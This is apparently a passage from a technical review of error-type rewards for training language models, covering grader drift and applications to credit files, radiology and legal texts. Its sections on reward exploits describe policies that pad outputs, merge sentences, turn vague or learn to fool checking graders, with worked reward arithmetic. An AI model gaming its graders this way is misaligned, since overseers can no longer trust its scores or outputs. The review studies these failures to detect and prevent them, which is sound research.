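The experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues included rewrites made without error labels, and those rewrites account for most of the improvement. Their method corrects each answer after the model has written it and leaves the model unchanged.

Sachdeva and colleagues first fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on expert labels from HaluQuestQA. This feedback model labels every sentence "complete" or "incomplete" and explains what is missing. It covers only incompleteness, the most serious problem they found in the answers. To limit invented web references in the explanations, they sampled 20 responses from the feedback model for each answer and kept the most consistent one. A second Llama 2 model then rewrote the answer using the feedback.

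In 37% of cases, the feedback model picked exactly the sentences that experts had marked, compared with 24% for the same Llama 2 model without fine-tuning and 25% for GPT-3.5. The feedback model chose a neighbouring sentence in another 24% of cases and something unrelated in 39%.

The next table shows the percentage of answers in which TIGERScore, an automatic error detector, found an error. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 contains Reddit users' requests for simple explanations.

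| Answers | HaluQuestQA | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 34.8% | 22.9% |
| Rewritten with a request to improve them | 1.3% | 20.9% | 10.1% |
| Rewritten with a request for completeness and accuracy | 1.3% | 18.7% | 6.1% |
| Rewritten with the feedback model's labels | 0.7% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Rewritten with experts' labels | 2.6% | – | – |

Asking for a more complete and accurate answer, without any labels, achieved 88% to 97% of the error reduction. On HaluQuestQA, the remaining difference was one faulty answer out of about 150. Experts' labels did slightly worse than the generic request, so either precise feedback mattered little or TIGERScore couldn't detect its benefits. The labels helped more clearly on ELI5, where they removed over a third of the errors that remained after the generic request.

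Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to the originals 84% of the time. They did not compare them with the generic rewrites, so their preference is evidence only for rewriting in general.

Rewriting has an advantage for omissions. A rewrite can add a missing maturity date to a memo, and the policy can then learn from the two versions where the date belongs.

### The same labels with and without a reward model

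Zhang and colleagues, CH-Wang and colleagues and *The Verification Horizon* all argue for doing without a reward model, but none trained one on the same labels for comparison. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) comes closer to that comparison. Annotators marked parts of 16,000 machine-written image descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or subjective analysis, and the researchers used the marks in two ways.

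The researchers tested two methods. In the first, they trained the model directly with an adapted form of DPO that raises the probability of accurate segments and lowers that of inaccurate ones. In the second, they trained a reward model to classify each sentence, then used it to choose the best of many descriptions from the original model. People checked the results on 50 images.

| Method | Descriptions written per image | Accurate content |
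|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 71% |
| Direct training, most probable tokens | 1 | 83% |
| Direct training, random sampling | 1 | 75% |
| Reward model chooses | 16 | 82% |
| Reward model chooses | 64 | 87% |

At best, direct training cut inaccurate content by 41% and the reward model cut it by 55%. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model's ability to score any new description, while direct training learns only from the marked ones. But to get this lead, the reward model needed 64 descriptions written for each one used. With 16, the two methods were about equal.

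The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, which would have trained the policy to write better descriptions in a single attempt. Reinforcement learning might have matched the 87%, or it might have exposed flaws in the reward model that choosing among 64 outputs doesn't. A first version of the reward model grouped subjective analysis with accurate statements and gave analysis very high scores, so a policy trained on it could have earned reward by commenting on the mood of a picture instead of describing its contents.

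When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model directly and treated analysis as an error, accuracy fell from 83% to 70%. They suspect this was because descriptions often ended with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely would also have made the model less likely to stop, so it would have kept writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe.

### Arguments for each route

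Models label errors less accurately than the people they imitate, which is a reason to train directly on human labels. Reinforcement learning would require a model to mark errors in new translations. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to do this for their model's translations, its character-level F1 against professional translators was only 19%. More recent AI labellers do better, so this reason for direct training is weaker than it was in 2024.

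Direct training also needs fewer models. Wu and colleagues used three reward models and a value model alongside the policy. Training without a reward model also prevents the policy from learning to produce outputs that such a model overrates. *The Verification Horizon* makes this risk its main objection to reward models, arguing that they reduce users' varied intentions to a fixed approximation that a stronger policy will exploit.

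Direct training is still vulnerable to bad labels, though. *PORT* points out that DPO and its successors generally assume clean data, which developers rarely have. If an AI labeller wrongly flags correct financial ratios, a policy trained directly on those labels will learn to avoid ratios too.

The strongest argument for a reward model is that the policy changes during training. Once a policy has learned to read debt figures correctly, its remaining mistakes may be of a kind that is rare in the old labels. A reward model can still score the new outputs, though perhaps less accurately. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) notes that this mismatch between policy and data has led researchers to refresh preference data repeatedly. At the $1.65 per answer that Wu and colleagues paid for human labels, marking 10,000 new outputs would cost $16,500 each time. A reward model can also be reused on other policies.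 Gunjal and colleagues' reward model raised the share of accurate content in mPLUG-OWL's descriptions from 48% to 71%, although it had not been trained on that model's outputs.

Adjustable weights are a weaker argument for using reward models. Wu and colleagues changed the balance between relevance and accuracy by reweighting their reward models, without new labels, but a developer could similarly adjust the weight that Zhang and colleagues' loss gives each error span. Either change requires training the policy again.

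Some methods combine the two routes by training directly on labels created by a model. *2D-DPO* (2024) has GPT-4 score each sentence on several aspects of quality and builds the scores into DPO. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) trains a detector to find errors in image descriptions, has a second model rewrite them, and gives pairs with more severe errors more weight in DPO. A developer could run such a detector on fresh outputs after each round of training. The policy could still learn the detector's mistakes, but only from one round to the next, and people could check a sample of the new labels between rounds.

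## How graders drift during training and over time

Checking new labels between training rounds helps only if the checker's standard stays the same. Grader drift is a change over time in how well a grader's scores match the intended standard. It has four causes, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of grading.

| Cause | What changes | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People revise their standards | Human labels | Practitioners grading whole outputs |
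| A new AI labeller replaces the old one | AI labels | Rubric graders compared on the same answers |
| The policy moves away from the reward model's training data | Outputs | Segment rewards, and holistic rewards on altered text |
| The policy learns what the reward model fails to punish | Outputs | Mostly rubric rewards, some rewards for reasoning steps |

In the last two cases the reward model stays exactly the same. Its scores become less accurate because it is reading different text.

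### People revise their standards

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that extracted names from tweets. The participants marked outputs good or bad, and a tool chose the checks that best matched their marks. Five of the nine wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns.

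Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that a longer session would have ended it, because the criteria depended on which outputs people saw. Consistency isn't a sure sign of good labels, since one participant twice gave a bad grade just to match earlier grades.

An analyst who labels loan memos could drift in the same way. If every memo from the policy praises the borrower's office, the analyst might mark the first 20 remarks as irrelevant and then stop noticing them. The policy's bad habit would have changed the analyst's standard, and a reward model trained on all the labels would learn from contradictory labels for the same kind of remark.

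The participants were inventing their own criteria, so annotators with written guidelines should drift less, but guidelines don't fix a standard completely. Examiners call it rater drift when a marker gradually becomes stricter or more lenient, and Shankar and colleagues note that teachers often revise their rubrics as they mark. Some change is noise, like the inconsistency of Kocmi and colleagues' translation specialists when they repeated their own work. Drift, unlike noise, has a direction, such as an annotator marking irrelevance less often each month.

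### A new AI labeller

A developer who uses another company's model as a labeller may have to switch models when that company retires it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an idea of how much the labels could change. They had several models check the same answers against rubrics, compared each verdict with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and reported the results as percentages of all rubric items.

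| Grader and subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

In science, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate is 15.4 points higher than the panel's, and GPT-OSS-120B's is 3.1 points higher. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B would therefore lower the pass rate by about 12 points even if the answers stayed the same. In medicine, the same switch would lower it by only about 2 points, because GPT-4o-mini's wrong passes and wrong fails largely cancel out. A developer who watched only the average score could therefore miss a large change in individual labels. Two versions of the same model may differ less than these two models.

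### The policy moves away from the training data

Wu and colleagues trained their reward models for question answering on outputs from the starting policy and kept them fixed while PPO changed the policy. They did not use these models to score ChatGPT's answers because they doubted the models would generalise to those answers. The same doubt applies to the policy's own outputs if it changes enough during training.

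The factual reward model often misjudged sentences that rephrased the source heavily instead of copying it. Wu and colleagues also inspected 20 mistakes by the relevance model, and all of them concerned background information rather than direct answers. These mistakes suggest that a policy that began to paraphrase more or add more background would get less reliable rewards, even if it wasn't exploiting the reward models.

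*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) reports the same weakness in holistic reward models. The models picked the better answer of a pair less often after Pathmanathan and Huang made answers wordier, repeated or misspelled harmful phrases, or put harmful words in capitals.

### The policy learns what the reward model misses

A reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar text can raise or lower a score. Training favours outputs whose scores are too high, so the policy increasingly exploits the mistakes that raise its score. As this over-optimisation develops, true quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) with first measuring this pattern for learned reward models.

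Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the score Claude gave the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, every science answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

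A fixed bias in either grader can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. Claude could have become less accurate as the answers became stranger, but the empty headings and lists make it more likely that the answers really got worse.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric items that the training grader newly passed and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

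In roughly a third of the wrongly passed items, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In another third, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, and in the rest it accepted text that was merely on the right topic. These proportions barely changed during training or between graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes. A developer could therefore test a grader for these weaknesses before training.

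The closest evidence on segment rewards comes from mathematics. According to *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards from two existing step-level reward models rose quickly while the policy's outputs became repetitive and its accuracy fell. A third reward model, which tied each step's reward to the final result, avoided this, but a memo has no final answer to tie rewards to.

Wu and colleagues had people judge answers only after training had finished. Those judgements show fewer errors than before training, but not whether quality had peaked earlier.

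### Exploits of segment rewards

**Padding.** The payment for extra segments already gives a policy a reason to add safe sentences. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, describe policies that learned to split mathematical work into many trivial steps, which the grader marked correct. One of their reward formulas shows the incentive:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

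The final verdict is 1 if the grader accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. A solution with one wrong step out of four gets 0.30 from the first term. Adding 12 trivial correct steps raises that to 0.375 without fixing the mistake.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a similar problem when training adds up step rewards. Steps that described how to approach a problem scored better than attempts to solve it, so the policy learned to plan without solving. The equivalent in a memo would be a sentence like "It is important to consider the borrower's leverage". The paper proposes using the lowest step reward instead of the sum. Padding the loan memo would then no longer raise the reward, but correcting only one or two of its three false sentences wouldn't raise it either.

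The policy could learn to be vague, for example by replacing the net debt figure in S2 with "Net debt remains at a manageable level", which leaves the grader no figure to check. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, a relevant but vague sentence that nobody can fault earns 0.8, while an exact figure with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.7 on average. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the vague sentence contains no factual error.

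This argument rests on the reward formula, since Wu and colleagues did not measure vagueness. The rubric evidence makes it more plausible. In 21% of the wrongly passed items that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the grader had checked only whether the text was on the right topic. Such a grader might accept "the loan's maturity profile" as a statement of when the loan matures. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimisation in general to rewards that can't separate excellent responses from merely great ones. A reward of +1 for every sentence without an error has this weakness because it scores all error-free sentences the same.

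A policy could raise its reward by changing where sentences begin and end, without correcting any errors. If each sentence is a segment, combining the false sentences S2, S4 and S6 into "Net debt fell to $18m, which is 1.5 times EBITDA of $12m, so the borrower complies" would replace three penalties of 0.2 with one and raise the memo's total reward from 1.05 to 1.45. Splitting the true statement in S1 into two sentences would add a further 0.8. The policy could also write "The limit is 2.0 times. The borrower is inside it." A grader that reads one sentence at a time can't tell what "it" refers to in the second sentence.

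Rahman and colleagues saw a version of this when policies put a whole solution into a single step. *Stop Summation* describes the same collapse and traces it to a method of comparing outputs that penalised those with more steps. In another case, the policy wrote no solution steps at all. Because the grader read from left to right, it couldn't detect that nothing would follow, and it gave high rewards to meaningless text. Penalising each marked error instead of each faulty segment would remove the gain from merging sentences, but the reward model would have to count errors within a segment.

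AI labellers can also learn to exploit their reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques that matched human ones. The model wrote far too many critiques when the reward was recall, and eventually repeated identical ones when the reward was F1. Anyone who trains a labeller to match human error marks should therefore count duplicate marks only once.

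### What each check can detect

| Check | Changed people or AI labeller | Drift caused by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score a fixed set of outputs | Yes | No |
| Have people label current outputs | Only with old outputs mixed in | Yes |
| Have a stronger AI grader score current outputs | No | Yes, unless the policy fools it too |
| Track length, segment count and repetition | No | Padding and merging, but not vagueness |
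| Ask people for an overall preference | No | Faults missing from the list of error types |

Re-scoring a fixed set of outputs works well for detecting drift in people and AI labellers. If an analyst marked 30 irrelevant remarks in a set of memos in January and only 18 in the same memos in June, the memos can't be the reason for the difference. But a fixed reward model always gives the same text the same score, so it would look stable on this test even while the policy was exploiting it.

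Drift caused by the policy shows up only when people label its current outputs. Those labels can also change because the people have changed, so a developer should mix in some segments they labeled earlier, without identifying them. If people still label the old segments as before but agree less with the reward model on new ones, the change in the policy's outputs is the likely cause.

Suppose people label 400 segments early in training and another 400 later. The reward model agrees with 90% of the first set of labels and 84% of the second. The standard error of the difference is

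√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 400) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The 6-point fall is about 2.5 standard errors. If the segments were independent and the true agreement rate hadn't changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time.

Segments from one document aren't independent, though. A reward model that misses the wrong debt figure in S2 will probably also miss S4 and S6. To allow for this, multiply the standard error by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of segments per document and ρ is the correlation between results in the same document. If ρ is 0.1, the same 400 segments give different degrees of certainty:

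| Sample | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 400 documents, 1 segment each | 2.4 points | 2.5 |
| 80 documents, 5 segments each | 2.8 points | 2.1 |
| 20 documents, 20 segments each | 4.0 points | 1.5 |

Labelling a few segments from many documents is therefore more informative, although annotators then have to read more documents to understand the context.

The direction of the disagreements also suggests why they increase from 40 to 64 in this example. If the 24 extra ones are all errors that the reward model passed, the policy has probably learned to exploit it, but if they also include correct text that it failed, unfamiliar text is a better explanation. In Yang and colleagues' breakdown at step 600, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 35% to 54% of rubric items and wrongly failed at most 3.1%.

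Because raw agreement looks high when errors are rare, a developer should also track the share of faulty segments that the reward model catches.

### Cheaper checks and their limits

Human labels are expensive, so developers may prefer a stronger AI grader for routine checks. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader mistakes, describes an experiment in which policies trained against graders that reasoned before judging also learned to fool the stronger grader meant to check them. Their outputs won 89.6% of comparisons in a creative-writing test. In another experiment, however, an AI auditor with no information about the training grader flagged all six runs in which the policy was exploiting that grader.

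*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives a grader known biases, trains a policy against it, and checks whether an automated detector detects when the policy starts to exploit them. A developer could test such auditors the same way, by making a segment grader ignore false figures in the last paragraph and seeing which checks catch the result.

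Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no other grader. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main training runs, the measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which error has become more common. They could try it with a list of error types in place of the rubric, but Mahmoud and colleagues tested only rubrics.

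None of these checks fixes an incomplete list of error types. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts, even though the grader used in training was strong. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Fresh segment labels could miss a similar decline if the annotators use the same incomplete list, so some people should compare whole outputs without the list.

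### Remedies and their results

Some of the strongest evidence supports using a better grader during training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

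The most direct response to changes in the policy is to label its new outputs and retrain the reward model on them. However, there are no results to support this. Wu and colleagues kept their reward models fixed, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues retrained a grader during training. A retrained reward model would also learn any drift in the annotators' standards.

Developers can also average the scores of several reward models trained for the same purpose, so that the policy has to exploit flaws in most of them at once. Studies that Yang and colleagues cite found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation of holistic rewards but don't eliminate it. Wu and colleagues also use three reward models, but each looks for a different type of error. If their factual model misses a false sentence, neither of the others is trained to detect it.

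**REFORM.** Pathmanathan and Huang use a reward model to find its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Take the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss. Earlier work suggests that these pairs have the most influence on what it learns.
2. Have a well-trained policy write a new good answer. At each token, choose from its most probable continuations while favouring those that lower the reward.
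3. Have a policy trained on reversed preferences write a new bad answer, this time favouring continuations that raise the reward.
4. Keep the new answers that the reward model ranks wrongly against the other answer in the original pair. Add the corrected pairs to the data and train the reward model again.

On two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, this increased the number of training pairs by about 10%. The retrained models were more robust on average to wordiness, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set had 512 examples, so accuracy fell by about three examples on the first and nine on the second. Policies trained with the new reward models were as good as before or slightly better, with Gemini as the judge of harmfulness.

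Pathmanathan and Huang worked with holistic reward models, but their method could suit segment-level ones. A developer could change a figure in a correct sentence, so that the correct label is known in advance, then search for wordings that the factual model still passes. The search would need repeating as the policy changes, and they acknowledge that it can't find every weakness.

Yang and colleagues use rubric dropout, randomly leaving out some rubric items at each training step so that a trick aimed at one item doesn't raise the score every time. They grade all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining items, which keeps the scores comparable. The table shows Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, after over-optimisation had begun.

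| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropping 60% of the items on the medical questions reduced the largest model's score to 27.7%, lower than its score without dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that too few items remained to cover everything that makes an answer good.

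Most of these results come from single training runs. In the one repeated comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The gains in medicine could therefore be noise. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model in science are more convincing.

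They also tested a version that drops similar items together, because a near-duplicate of a dropped item can keep rewarding the same trick. This version beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six settings. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from comparing it with the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs in the 4B medical setting. The stronger run beat both runs of the new version.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given 67.5%, 10 points more than the later average with dropout. A developer who can regularly check the policy with a stronger grader would therefore gain more from keeping the best version than from using dropout.

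Dropout is also hard to apply to a short list of error types. The medical training rubrics had about 30 items on average, and the method always keeps at least three. Wu and colleagues use only three reward models, so that rule would leave nothing to drop. Without the rule, some training steps would have no relevance penalty, and padded outputs would get higher rewards in those steps.

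## Use on long professional documents

Most of the outputs in the training experiments would fit on one page, whereas a bank's credit file on a single borrower can be 40 pages long. No published study appears to have trained a policy on complete professional documents using segment-level rewards based on error types. Xu, Hao and colleagues trained on long research reports, but they rewarded paragraphs for relevance and coherence, not for avoiding specific types of error. *FLARE* used error types on long coding attempts but averaged the step scores into one reward. Most of the applied evidence comes from medicine and law and concerns how well experts and AI graders find errors, not what a policy learns from those errors.

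### From a six-sentence memo to a 40-page file

Suppose the policy expands the loan memo into a 40-page credit file of about 600 sentences and 16,000 words. Page 6 correctly gives net debt as $28m at the end of December. Page 31 tests the covenant: "With net debt of $18m, the ratio is 1.5 times." The $18m comes from the borrower's June accounts, but the covenant applies to the December figure. Page 40 recommends renewing the loan because the borrower complies.

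A grader that checks one sentence at a time could pass both figures. If it searches the bank's files for "$18m", it finds the June accounts, which seem to support page 31. To catch the error, the grader has to identify which file applies or compare page 31 with page 6, which gives a different figure.

Comparing every sentence with every other would take 179,700 comparisons. A faster method is to extract each figure along with what it measures, its date and its page, then compare only entries for the same quantity. If 40 quantities appear three times each, that leaves 120 comparisons. Dates matter as much as amounts. The 2025 marking guide in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* counts a money award as correct only if both the amount and the date from which interest runs match the judgment. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds patient timelines from hospital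 notes, has separate error types for invented dates and for dates less precise than the notes support. The $18m looks acceptable because page 31 gives no date.

People are unlikely to catch many of these errors unaided. Translators' F1 for inconsistencies was only 0.08, and their texts were far shorter than a credit file.

The most important error also has a smaller relative effect on the reward as the document grows. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, 600 true and relevant sentences receive a total reward of 480. If the verdict on page 40 were false, the total would fall by 1, or about 0.2%, and adding two safe sentences would more than make up for it.

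### Error labels for radiology reports

Radiology has some of the most developed error labels. A radiologist's report on a scan is short, but one wrong detail can change a patient's treatment. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives the example of a tumour reported as 4 cm instead of 8 cm. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) points out that a single score can penalise an error like that the same as a harmless difference.

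Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the results. The model counts six types of error: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, and comparisons with earlier scans that are invented or left out. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. Six radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports. Their counts of significant errors differed from one another by 0.83 per report on average, and the model's differed from theirs by 1.02.

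The GREEN score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Used as a reward, this formula can encourage repetition. A report with six matched findings and three significant errors scores 0.67. If the report repeats its correct findings and the grader counts them twice, the score rises to 0.80. Something similar happened in CheXalign, which used GREEN to choose the better reports for training. According to *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), GREEN rewarded reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition. Training on RadGraph-F1, which compares the medical terms in two reports, caused the opposite problem in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It produced very short reports and improved no other measure. Both metrics compare reports in detail but give the policy only one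 score per report.

Corbière and colleagues propose a grader that records every decision. It splits the AI-written report and a radiologist's reference report into individual findings, matches those that describe the same thing, and grades the differences on ten attributes, such as location, size and certainty. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" count as one contradiction rather than as an omission and an invention. The same method could match net debt on page 6 of the credit file with net debt on page 31.

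A language model inserted up to seven errors into each of the 300 CT reports used to test the grader. Two radiologists read each report without knowing what the model had inserted. The table shows agreement on error counts, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders rank the reports in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Comparison | Significant errors | All errors |
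|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with radiologist | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch with radiologists | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| One prompt to the same AI model | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The radiologists agreed fairly well on how many errors a report had but much less on how many were significant. Of the 1,582 errors they logged, they rated only 29% as significant, although all the planted errors were meant to be. Disagreement about significance is a problem for rewards that weight errors by severity. The detailed method was no more accurate overall than asking the model for a count in one prompt, but it lets a developer trace each error to a particular finding, which a segment reward requires.

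Written rules could reduce disputes about severity. *CRIMSON* (2026), another radiology metric, treats an error in measuring a lung nodule as significant if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules under 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger ones. A bank could base its rule on whether an error changes the covenant verdict. With EBITDA of $12m, the borrower breaches the covenant once net debt exceeds $24m. Writing $18m instead of $28m would therefore be critical, while writing $27m would be minor because it is still above the limit.

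Corbière and colleagues also compared 13 CT report-writing models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the model's reports had more significant errors than the template, even though the template missed every abnormality. The models found some abnormalities but invented more. A policy trained only to minimise errors might therefore learn to write the template. Similarly, if 95% of a bank's borrowers comply with their covenants, a file that always reports compliance will be right 95% of the time.

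### Clinical notes and discharge instructions

Omissions are easier to label in the source than in the output. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, labels a source sentence as an omission if it is important and the summary doesn't cover it. Two clinicians' labels had an F1 of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.72 on another, compared with 0.36 for translators who marked omissions as free spans. A bank could label sentences in the loan agreement the same way.

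*CuraView* (2026) labels each sentence of a hospital discharge summary with all of the error types that apply, out of seven. This avoids a problem with the fixed order of error types in Wu and colleagues' scheme, where a false statement is not labeled false if it is also irrelevant.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to training on errors labeled by type in a professional text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model read an account of a patient's hospital stay and wrote discharge instructions. An automatic detector flagged unsupported content, and the model revised its text. The original and revised versions then served as preference pairs for DPO, with no reward model. Clinicians counted errors of 11 types without knowing which model had written each text.

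| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' own instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with the best detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| DPO on revised texts | 7 | 8 | 15 |

DPO halved the number of errors, but only by reducing unsupported statements. The number of contradicted facts didn't change, which matters for documents where a contradiction could be the worst error. These counts are small. The error types were used to evaluate the method, but the loss didn't include them.

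Fine-tuning on clinicians' instructions nearly doubled the errors. One likely reason is that clinicians know things about the patient that the source text leaves out, so the model learned to add details it couldn't check. Training on credit files written by a bank's analysts could have the same effect if the analysts relied on calls with the borrower or on documents the policy isn't given.

### Legal answers and research reports

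In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) report from interviews that lawyers already review documents piece by piece. In their method, a language model splits an answer about a contract into separate points and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also adds a "missing" label for important content that the answer left out.

In a test on 150 answers, two lawyers gave the same correctness score to 77% when they scored whole answers on a five-point scale. Agreement rose to 88% when lawyers labelled the separate points in each answer. Agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. The correctness figures are less impressive than they look, because the answers are usually fully correct. If each lawyer rated 90% of them fully correct, they would agree on at least 81% by chance.

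One omission can also determine how experts judge a whole legal text. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The first gave minimal credit because the answer left out the decisive section of the law. The second accepted the reasoning because it implied that section. Three AI graders gave scores between 5.5 and 6. Their close agreement could hide a disagreement among examiners that a bank would want to settle before using the scores for training.

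AI graders have also done badly on longer legal writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on a written judgment for a Polish qualifying exam. All three failed, and an AI grader's scores differed substantially from the human scores. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so newer graders may do better.

Published error lists for research reports include faults in how an AI system worked as well as in what it wrote. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists failures to understand the request, combine information and verify results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) identifies 45 failure patterns, eight of which span several stages of the work. These include an early error that spreads to later stages, like the wrong debt figure in the credit file, and a right result reached for the wrong reason.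 Some of these faults can't be labeled in any sentence of the report, so a developer would have to score them for the whole report or for a step in the record of the work.

Finance has rubrics, but there seems to be no comparable public dataset that marks the location and type of errors in credit files or similar documents. The table compares the main examples from other fields, with approximate lengths.

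| Source | Text and approximate length | Error labels | Who labelled | Policy trained on the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Chest X-ray reports, a paragraph | 6 types, 2 severities | GPT-4, checked against radiologists | Yes, in CheXalign, with one score per report |
| Corbière and colleagues | CT reports, up to a page or so | 10 attributes, 4 levels of urgency | AI grader, checked against radiologists | No |
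| Seethakantha and colleagues | Discharge instructions, up to a page or so | 11 types | Detectors for training, clinicians for testing | Yes, with DPO |
| Enguehard and colleagues | Contract answers, a few sentences | 4 labels | Language model and lawyers | No |

### What expert labels would cost

Wu and colleagues' annotators took about six minutes to mark the errors in an answer of roughly 75 words. At that rate, a 16,000-word credit file would take about 21 hours. If a credit analyst costs $150 an hour, marking one file would cost about $3,200, or twice that if two analysts each mark it.

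The true time could easily be half or double this estimate. It could be shorter because an analyst who has read the accounts can use that knowledge throughout the file, whereas Wu and colleagues' annotators had to read new sources for each answer. But those sources were only a few Wikipedia passages, and an analyst might need to search hundreds of pages to check one figure, which would take longer.

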